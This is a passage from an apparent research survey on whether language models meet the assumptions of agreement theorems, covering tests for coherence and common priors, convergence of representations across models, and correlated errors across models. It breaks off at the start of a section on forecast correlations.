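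People also fail such tests. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that when models give percentages for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely", the totals are closer to 100 than when people do. Konigsberg replies to such comparisons that humans only fall short of the theorem's conditions, while models lack the beliefs the theorem is about. But if incoherent answers don't show that people lack beliefs, they can't by themselves show that models lack them.

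### The martingale test

An agent that updates correctly cannot expect its forecast to move in a particular direction. For example, Bob's possible posteriors for a winning ticket average to his prior of 1/2. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*.

According to Kim, Lee and colleagues in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated the martingale property on artificial tasks such as random number generation, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues instead used ordinary multiple-choice questions, and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, which is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The drift nearly vanished when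 the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently.

He and colleagues looked at reasoning instead. They used GPT-4o to judge how strongly six models, from GPT-4o to Llama 4 Maverick, favoured an answer at successive steps, and measured whether a model's current belief predicted the next change in it. The relation was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope per step was small for forecasting questions (0.037) and larger for contested questions of value (0.103).

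A positive slope can occur even when a model updates well, because the martingale property concerns what the agent itself expects. If a model's first answers are too cautious, good reasoning will raise its high probabilities and lower its low ones, which produces a positive slope. On forecasting questions, however, set-ups that departed further from the martingale property were less accurate, so caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

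### How much coherence is enough?

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which Andrews proposes as a standard for language models, makes part of this dispute testable. A model's answers fit some probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. Checking this doesn't require knowing what is true. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow is coherent, though badly wrong. The theorems about agreement and equilibrium also still hold when agents make that kind of error.

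The model's answers must be coherent on one set of facts, and its posteriors must also follow from conditioning. The same distribution has to predict how the model answers when its prompt contains a new document, and rewording or an irrelevant remark should make no difference. A model that met these conditions would satisfy everything the theorems assume about a believer. Konigsberg could still deny that it believed anything, but that would no longer be a reason to think that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply.

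Two models can have a real disagreement even if neither is perfectly coherent. Suppose one model gives an election result a probability of 0.62 and another gives it 0.55, with the same documents in their prompts. Any single probability distribution must differ from at least one of these answers by 0.035 or more. If each model's answers fit its own distribution to within 0.002, as GPT-OSS-120B's did on average for share prices, incoherence cannot explain the gap, and the models do hold different probabilities. If the error is 0.2, as it was for Mistral Small 3.2, one distribution might fit both models' answers about as well as two separate distributions would, and a gap of 0.07 is no evidence that the models disagree.

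## Testing for a common prior from present beliefs

Two models with the same documents in their prompts may assign probabilities of 0.62 and 0.55 to the same election result and still have a common prior, because each may have learned something in training that the other did not. We can't check this by comparing their beliefs before training, because an untrained network has no beliefs about elections. But whether a common prior exists depends only on the agents' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other, and economists have found several ways to test for one.

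### When there was never an earlier stage

Gul questioned whether a common prior means anything for agents who never went through a stage without their private information. Copies of a model go through such a stage before an operator gives them documents, but models trained on different corpora mostly don't. To represent what two such models think the other might believe, a modeller has to add further states of the world.

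Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, use an example to question Aumann's defence of common priors, which asks what the agents would believe if they had the same information. In the example, two agents both know some fact, and it is common knowledge that neither knows whether the other knows it. A model of this needs a state in which the fact is false, even though both agents know it is true. To apply Aumann's defence, agent 1 would need to have agent 2's information, which leaves open whether agent 1 knows the fact, and agent 1 can hardly be unsure about that. Dekel and Gul accept priors when there is a real stage before the agents get their information, as with bidders who have not yet taken their samples from an oil field.

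Bonanno and Nehring start with the case in which every agent's beliefs are common knowledge. A common prior then simply means that the agents have the same beliefs. When beliefs are partly private, they propose that it means agreement on every aspect of belief that is common knowledge. An aspect can be the probability of an event or the expected value of some quantity, but it can't be whether an agent is certain. If Ann sees how a fair coin landed and Bob doesn't, it is common knowledge that she is certain and he isn't, yet they don't disagree. To exclude such cases, Bonanno and Nehring require that if two distributions give an aspect the same value, any mixture of them does too. For two agents, they prove that a common prior exists exactly when the agents agree on all such aspects, a condition that doesn't refer to an earlier time.

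Agreement about the probabilities of events is not enough, as an example of Gul's shows. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining. Agent 2 doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the weather, agent 1 thinks these two figures are equally likely. That is already odd, because if agent 2's figure reflected any evidence, the higher one should be likelier when it rains. Yet apart from the trivial event that includes every state, there is no event for which both agents' probabilities are common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem finds nothing wrong. Bonanno and Nehring expose the disagreement with an asset that pays these amounts:

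| | Agent 2 gives rain 0.4 | Agent 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 0.22 |
| **No rain** | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Agent 1 expects 0.11 from the asset in either kind of weather, and agent 2 expects 0.12 with either figure. These expectations are common knowledge and they differ, so no common prior exists.

A common prior in this sense can be a weak condition. Suppose one person is certain that Harsanyi's name is spelled "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees, while another knows the right spelling and knows about the mistake. The two pass the test, but only with a prior that puts all its probability on the situation the first person imagines. To carry over results such as Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium, Bonanno and Nehring add the condition that everyone's beliefs are correct and that everyone is certain of this, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. This condition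 is demanding for language models, which sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence.

### A bet that every type would accept

The rain example suggests a more practical test, since agent 1 would gladly sell the asset at 0.115 and agent 2 would gladly buy it. A smaller example shows how the test works in general. Agent 1 is of type a or b and agent 2 is of type c or d, so there are four states, ac, ad, bc and bd. Type a assigns probability 0.8 to c, and type b assigns 0.5 to c. Type c assigns probability 0.8 to a, and type d assigns 0.5 to a.

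Agent 1's type a assigns odds of 4 to 1 to c against d, and type b assigns even odds, so type a's odds are 4 times as high as type b's. Agent 2's type c assigns odds of 4 to 1 to a against b, and type d assigns even odds, so the ratio between their odds is also 4. In any single distribution over the four states, these two ratios are equal, because both are the probability of ac times that of bd, divided by the probability of ad times that of bc. Here they match, and the common prior is 4/7 on ac and 1/7 on each of the other states.

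Now let type d give a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The odds for type d become 1 to 4, and agent 2's ratio rises to 16 while agent 1's is still 4. No common prior exists. In effect, agent 2 thinks that a goes with c and b goes with d much more strongly than agent 1 does. A bet can exploit this by paying agent 2 in the matching states and agent 1 in the others:

| | ac | ad | bc | bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
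| **Paid to agent 1** | −1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| **Paid to agent 2** | 1 | −5 | −3 | 2 |

Type a expects 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.2, and type b expects 0.5. Type c expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, and type d expects 0.6. Every type expects to gain, so neither agent can infer the other's type from its acceptance of the bet, and neither has a reason to reconsider when the other accepts.

With a common prior, no such bet exists. If both of agent 1's types expected to gain, agent 1 would gain on average under the prior, and the same would hold for agent 2. But the payments add up to zero in every state, so the two averages under the shared prior must also add up to zero. Morris and, independently, Yossi Feinberg proved the harder converse, that in a finite model without a common prior there is some bet that every type expects to gain from. For two agents, each agent's possible priors are the weighted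 averages of the beliefs of that agent's types. If the two sets of priors don't overlap, a flat surface can separate them, and the coefficients in the equation of that surface are the payments of the bet.

The condition that every type expects a gain is stricter than it may look. Suppose a coin toss that both agents see gives them the original beliefs after heads and the changed beliefs after tails. A common prior exists, but it gives tails probability zero. No bet gives all eight types an expected gain, because none can do so for all four types after heads. But a bet that is void after heads and pays the amounts above after tails gives some types an expected gain and none an expected loss. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, study this second kind of bet. In a finite model, such a bet is impossible exactly when some common prior gives every type positive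 probability. They extend the test to infinitely many states, where they show that, in general, no distribution or set of distributions can represent the property the test detects. They therefore prefer the term "consistency of beliefs", which doesn't mention a prior.

### Averaging back and forth

If no bet is available, a common prior exists, and a procedure from Samet (1998), *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, can find it. Samet imagines asking Eve what return she expects on a stock, then Adam what he expects her answer to be, then Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second sequence of questions starts with Adam. Each sequence of answers converges to a number that is common knowledge between them. They have a common prior if and only if, for every possible stock, both sequences converge to the same number. That number is the stock's expected return under the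 common prior.

In the four-type example, the "stock" can be something that pays 1 in state ac and nothing otherwise. Starting with agent 1, the answers are:

| Who answers | Original beliefs | After the change to type d |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a: 0.800, b: 0 | a: 0.800, b: 0 |
| Agent 2 | c: 0.640, d: 0.400 | c: 0.640, d: 0.160 |
| Agent 1 | a: 0.592, b: 0.520 | a: 0.544, b: 0.400 |
| Agent 2 | c: 0.578, d: 0.556 | c: 0.515, d: 0.429 |
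| Limit | 0.571 | 0.488 |

Each answer is an average of the answers before it, so the gap between an agent's two types keeps shrinking. With the original beliefs, starting with either agent leads to 0.571, which is the 4/7 that the common prior gives to ac. The two results must match because averaging under a common prior leaves the overall expectation unchanged at every step. After the change, starting with agent 1 leads to 0.488 and starting with agent 2 leads to 0.546.

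Samet's theorem covers any finite number of agents, provided that each agent takes infinitely many turns. The test needs to cover only assets that pay out in a single state. The theorem assumes that every type gives positive probability to every state in which that type occurs.

### Why more questions don't help

Samet's sequences are infinite, but an interviewer can ask only finitely many questions. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) shows how much this limit weakens the test. In its main example, the owner of an asset and a potential buyer have no common prior. The asset is worth 1 or 2, and it is common knowledge that the owner gives the low value a probability of 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3. The owner expects a value of 4/3 and the buyer 5/3, so both would like to trade at 1.50.

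Now replace the difference in priors with a difference in information. Eight tickets are equally likely. The asset is worth 1 if the ticket is L1, L2, L3 or L4, and 2 if it is H1, H2, H3 or H4. The owner and buyer learn only which of these cells contains the ticket:

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| **Owner** | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} |
| **Buyer** | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} |

If the ticket is L1, the owner assigns probability 2/3 to the low value and the buyer assigns it 1/3, as before. Each is also certain of the other's probability. Their beliefs first differ from those in the original story one level up. The owner can't rule out L2. At L2, the buyer couldn't rule out H3, where the owner would know that the asset is worth 2. With sixteen tickets, the beliefs match the original story for one more level, and each further doubling adds another.

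Lipman proves that for any finite model that satisfies *weak consistency*, and any finite depth of beliefs about beliefs, some model with a common prior matches the agents' beliefs exactly to that depth. Weak consistency means it is common knowledge that nobody gives positive probability to the possibility that an event happens and someone else gives that event probability zero. An agent violates this condition if it is certain both that the asset's value is low and that the other agent has ruled that out.

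If an interviewer asked two language models for their probabilities, their estimates of each other's probabilities, and so on through ten levels, no answers that satisfy weak consistency would refute a common prior. A printed "0%" might refute one if another model gives the outcome a positive probability, but it might also be a small probability rounded down. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* makes a related assumption, that a model never gives zero probability to anything that can happen in a game. That condition compares a model's predictions with actual play, whereas Lipman's compares agents' beliefs with each other.

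Four numbers were enough to refute a common prior in the four-type example because the example assumes it is common knowledge that a, b, c and d are the only types and that they have exactly these beliefs. Asking agents about their beliefs can't establish that, however many levels the questions cover. Lipman makes the more general point that giving up the common prior assumption is almost the same as giving up common knowledge. In his example, the owner and buyer want to trade at 1.50 whichever one is given up.

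Lipman warns that agents whose beliefs match through many levels of reasoning about each other's beliefs can behave very differently in a game, so we can't conclude that common priors are nearly always a good approximation.

### Almost common priors

Adding hidden tickets makes a common prior easy to find. If the set of types is fixed, however, even a tiny change to just one of the four numbers in the original example makes the ratios unequal, and then there is no common prior. Probabilities measured from language models will never match exactly, so a yes-or-no test on four types would almost always give the answer no. A measure of how far the agents are from having a common prior would be more useful.

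Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, provides such a measure. For two agents, it takes the closest pair of priors that could have produced their beliefs, adds up the absolute differences between the two priors over all the states, and halves the total. Hellman calls the result the *prior distance*, and it is zero exactly when a common prior exists. In the changed example, the closest priors are:

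| | ac | ad | bc | bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 20/35 | 5/35 | 5/35 | 5/35 |
| **Agent 2** | 20/35 | 2/35 | 5/35 | 8/35 |

Moving 3/35 of probability from ad to bd turns one prior into the other, so the prior distance is 3/35, or about 0.086. The agents need not ever have held these priors.

If both agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by no more than the prior distance. For example, if two models' prior distance were 0.086, it could be common knowledge that one assigns an event 0.62 and the other 0.55, but not that one assigns it 0.62 and the other 0.50.

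Similarly, if the payments to each agent span at most 2 units from lowest to highest, no bet can give every type an expected gain above the prior distance. The bet in the example spans 7 units, from −2 to 5, so its limit is 3.5 × 3/35 = 0.3, and the smallest expected gain of any type is 0.2. The limit rises in proportion to the stakes, but Hellman points out that raising them soon becomes impractical. If the prior distance is below one in a billion, a bet may have to put billions of dollars at stake for everyone to expect more than a few pennies.

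New information can reduce the prior distance but never increase it. If type a learns whether agent 2 is c or d, the changed example has a common prior, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. The mismatch between 4 and 16 came from following the odds in a loop, from ac to ad to bd to bc and back. Type a no longer compares ac with ad, so the loop is broken and the odds can't contradict each other. For two agents, Hellman proves that if the types form a single connected group, the number of such learning steps needed to reach a common prior is at most the number of states, minus the total number of types, plus one. Here that is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The bound doesn't depend on the initial prior distance.

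### A test for two language models

An experimenter could build the four-type example out of ordinary documents. One model reads either a report that firm A's sales rose or one that they fell, and the other reads one of two such reports about firm B. Each model is told which two reports the other might have read, and gives the probability that the other's firm did well. Running each model on both of its reports, each time in a fresh context, yields the four numbers. A model that expects the whole industry to rise and fall together will have a high ratio, and one that expects the firms to take each other's customers will have a ratio below 1.

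With two possible reports each, the test can detect only a difference in how strongly the models link the two firms. The models could differ about how often sales rise in general and still pass. With three possible reports each, there are nine states and six types, which gives 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 independent comparisons instead of one.

Incoherent answers are the most obvious problem. If each reported probability could be off by up to 0.05, a true ratio of 4 could come out between about 2.5 and 6.9, and a true ratio of 16 between 9 and about 32. The test could still distinguish the two agents in the example, but not agents with ratios of 4 and 6. Potash's most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough for this test, but many models are much worse.

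A good control is to put one model in both roles. Bonanno and Nehring apply their condition to a single person at different times, including one who forgets things, and it applies equally well to one model in different contexts. If a model's prior distance from itself is 0.05, a distance of 0.06 from another model is poor evidence of different priors. The control would also test whether copies of a model share a prior, which one of Luo and colleagues' equilibrium results for wagering assumes.

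The experimenter might prefer to offer the models bets, in case their stated probabilities don't guide their actions. Yamin and colleagues recommend checking that a model acts on the same belief when the decision changes but the facts don't. They add that passing such checks is closer to failing to refute the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A refused bet is also hard to interpret, since the model may simply be unwilling to gamble.

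Common knowledge is harder to arrange, because two models may interpret the same notice differently even when the experimenter puts it in both contexts. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models announced their intended actions before each round of a repeated game. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The announcements came from players with something to gain, so models may well interpret a neutral notice more consistently. Still, it would be risky to assume that two developers' models would draw the same conclusions from it.

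Approximate common knowledge may be enough to test for a common prior. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit, 2025) cites a theorem that if agents have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 1 − p. At p = 0.95, the gap between 0.62 and 0.55 would rule out a common prior, but at p = 0.9 it would not. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents who know only the ranges in which each other's probabilities lie. This bound suits language models, whose answers vary from sample to sample.

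This test does not cover differences that come from training. To treat the training corpus as private information, the experimenter would have to train a separate copy of the model on each possible corpus. That is far too expensive with the largest models, so the test can show only whether two finished models have a common prior over the documents they might be given.

*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that uses only how often each pair of forecasts occurs, and doesn't require beliefs about beliefs. Suppose two models forecast the same 100 questions. One assigns a probability of 1/5 on 50 of them, the other assigns 2/5 on 50, and 45 questions are in both groups. With a common prior, the event should happen on average in 10 of the first model's 50 questions and in 20 of the second's. The 45 shared questions can account for at most 10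 of those 20, so the other 10 would have to come from only 5 questions, which is impossible. For two agents and a yes-or-no event, the paper also shows that any pattern of forecasts that meets all conditions of this kind could have been produced by some common prior and some private information.

The test must treat the questions as random draws and their frequencies as prior probabilities, which may not match the models' beliefs. It also ignores any information the models have about each other, so it misses many differences that the four-type test would detect. Two models can still fail it if their forecasts move in opposite directions. When the event has a 50% chance of happening, a common prior requires the covariance between the two forecasts to be at least −1/32.

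## Shared representations and shared errors across models

Researchers have studied how much training makes models differ by comparing how separately trained models process inputs and what mistakes they make. Giving two already trained models different documents can't show this. The separately trained models are more alike than their different developers, architectures and corpora would suggest, but this is only indirect evidence about their priors.

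### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Before a neural network produces an output, it turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. The list defines a point in a space where inputs the network treats as similar lie close together. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so the numbers themselves aren't comparable, but the pattern of distances between points can still be compared.

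*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared representation. Different kinds of data can have the same source, as when a photograph and a caption show the same car. As models improve, they capture more about the sources of their data, so they should grow more alike. The paper proposes that the shared representation is of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. If models trained on different corpora all learned that distribution, they would have something close to a common prior.

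Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer that it could learn. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Like Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions, these arguments are about where learning eventually leads, and they don't show how far today's models have converged.

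Huh and colleagues measured similarity by giving images from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images closest to the image in the vision model's space and the ten captions closest to the caption in the language model's space. The score is the share of these neighbours that come from the same pairs. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama and found a score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

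Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also had more similar representations to one another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) adds some support from models that predict how a visual scene will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one model's representations to the other's preserved the ability to plan, though architecture limited this.

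### Critiques and replications

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons larger networks can look more similar than they are. On some measures, networks that use more numbers to represent each input score higher even when they have nothing in common. Studies also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. The researchers corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

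After this correction, measures that compare all the distances at once showed much less convergence. For one widely used measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

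Koepke and colleagues argue that even the evidence from neighbours is weak. In a collection of only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With 15 million candidates, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Moving to the larger collection reduced the agreement score for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. The score held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, so the two models do agree about broad categories. The link between agreement and ability also levelled off among recent language models when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

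*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies conflict because some use stricter tests than others. Finding the same ten neighbours among millions is harder than finding them among a thousand, so at least part of the drop comes from the change of scale. The paper also shows that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. When Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether models are converging on the same distances.

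*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found convergence in a larger structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the overlap, so this result adds less than it seems to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

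Most of this dispute is about text and images, and language models are much more similar to one another than to image models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models the same detailed captions of photographs and compared how each model ranked the distances between captions within a category, such as one kind of animal. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. Two agents built on different language models are therefore likely to organise the same text in much the same way.

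### From representations to probabilities

Two models can represent questions in the same way and still give different probabilities. Suppose both reduce a question about an election to the number 1, and each converts a number x into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)). If w is 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, the first gives 0.73 and the second 0.95. The models would rank all such questions in the same order but disagree about nearly every one. Post-training could produce such a difference, since it made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

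Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified form of *contrastive learning*, in which a model learns which inputs belong together. With enough data, two learners with different training objectives agree on the order of the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. Experiments on the simplified model confirmed this, but several of the theorem's predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

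*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar patterns of distances don't establish what the representations are about, so some of the similarity could be spurious. Koepke and colleagues also cite findings that models can behave alike even when their internal representations don't match.

### When both models are wrong

A model's answers are more closely related to its probabilities than its representations are. But two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the questions they both get wrong are more informative.

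*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. In the third, 20 models rated the fit between résumé and job description for 1,800 pairs.

When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce a match one time in three. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than random choice would produce. The models' errors in rating résumés, measured against human ratings, were also correlated.

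Models from the same company made matching errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only dataset for which Kim and colleagues knew the models' architectures. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors. On Helm, the errors of a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched those of the models it was compared with about 5.5 points more often, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate.

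Together, the measured characteristics explained 34% of the variation between pairs on HuggingFace, 61% on Helm and 42% in the résumé ratings. These figures include the effect of accuracy, so company and architecture alone explain less. Models from different companies can also be connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

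Errors this similar can have practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by every firm. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models didn't give them many independent chances.

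### What counts as chance

Uniform random choice is a low baseline for agreement because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting. If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two models choosing independently will match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, which is more than the 60% observed on HELM. The results of Kim and colleagues therefore show that models tend to choose the same wrong options, but a high agreement rate for one pair doesn't show that those two models have a particular connection to each other.

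Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same questions. They then asked whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes.

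Tieman and Markou measured how alike two models' writing was by collecting 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressing them with a file-compression program. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They repeated this with the order of the text scrambled so they could remove similarity that came only from how often each character appeared.

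Models whose writing differed more in this sense shared fewer mistakes on each of the ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, though the relation was statistically clear on only four individual benchmarks. Shared mistakes above the baseline fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The score barely varied with how much the responses differed in meaning (0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes).

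Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected. This may be partly because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that both fail on the hardest questions score above zero even if they are not otherwise alike. The compression measure also does not identify what makes two models alike. Tieman and Markou note that it can reflect weights, post-training, prompts or sampling settings.

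*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looks at confident mistakes on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding asked GPT-4.1 and three Claude models the same 46 questions many times and took each model's most common answer. The baseline allowed for the models' preferences among the letters A to D. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15% of the time even when Ding shuffled the options.

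| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku 4.5** | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| **Opus 4.7** | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The results are statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, and all three are based on very few questions. When the models shared a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 gave it in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so the matches didn't come from unsure models guessing alike by chance. All four models missed the same six questions. On one of them, the official answer is B and every model chose D. Ding thinks a minority of GPQA questions may be ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case some of these shared "errors" could be correct.

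Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report an even higher rate of agreement on wrong answers. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't report how often this would happen by chance, so the figure doesn't show how much the models have in common beyond a tendency to pick tempting options.

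In their results, a majority vote among the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote scored much lower than that because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

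The hardest questions suggest several reasons for this. Two were about a resolution that wasn't included in the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. On others, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a more concrete option. One question had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". Models could share all these failures without having learned the same falsehood. But these were among the ten hardest of 305 questions, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the wider pattern to shared misconceptions, often about a tempting wrong option.

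### Questions with no right answer

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, examined responses to open-ended prompts. According to Tieman and Markou, it found that each model repeats itself across samples and that different models produce similar responses. Tieman and Markou used prompts from the same collection and found that the average similarity in meaning between two models' responses ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 depending on the pair, where 1 means identical. In one case, GPT-4o-mini and Granite 4.1 built their jokes around the same peanut pun.

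A flawed answer key can't explain these similarities. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, which suggests that the similarity isn't only due to prompts that allow few good answers. Post-training may contribute. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that a single model's responses were less varied after training on human preferences. If developers reward similar styles, their models could give similar creative responses without assigning similar probabilities to events.

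### What shared errors imply about priors

Two models can make the same error for different reasons, which have different implications for a common prior. If both corpora repeat the same false claim, the models may have drawn the same conclusion from shared evidence, even if they would interpret other evidence differently. If a wrong multiple-choice option misleads two models that learned from different texts, they may generalise in the same way, which is closer to having a common prior. If the answer key is wrong, the shared error is not evidence of shared training data or a common prior. The rate at which the models' answers match does not distinguish between these cases.

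Further tests could help distinguish these explanations. Experts could recheck the answer key for questions that most models miss. Researchers could compare the models' wrong answers with those of people, since a wrong option that both often choose is probably just a good distractor. The most direct test would be to train models on separate corpora and put a false claim in only one corpus.

Even identical answers can come from very different probabilities. Suppose the correct option is C, and three models give these probabilities to the two leading options:

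| | Option B | Option C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 0.40 | 0.35 | B |
| **Model 2** | 0.95 | 0.03 | B |
| **Model 3** | 0.37 | 0.38 | C |

Models 1 and 2 make the same mistake, so a study of wrong answers would count them as a match, even though model 1's probabilities are much closer to those of model 3, which answers correctly. Forecasts are better evidence of similarity because they record the probabilities themselves. Two models with a common prior can also make different mistakes after reading different documents.

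The models would also need to know how their errors are related. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, both are right on 49% of the questions and both choose the same wrong option on 3%, so an answer they agree on is correct 0.49 / 0.52 = 94% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 60% and both wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their shared failures, as on Helm, an answer they agree on is correct only 0.60 / 0.72 = 83% of the time.

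One model might assume that its errors are independent of its partner's, while the partner assumes they overlap. The two could give identical answers to every exam question and still draw different conclusions from their agreement. Agents with a common prior must also agree about how their errors are related, and for Aumann's theorem to apply, the prior they share must be common knowledge. Researchers can learn from a leaderboard that two models make the same mistakes, but that doesn't give the models common knowledge of it.

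## How far models differ on probabilities and forecasts

When researchers ask several models for the same number, such as the probability of an event, the answers are close in some studies and far apart in others. The gap depends on the questions, the models and especially how researchers measure it.

### How a shared outcome inflates a correlation

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts left them out. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and at 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the models work as "a single oracle with noise".

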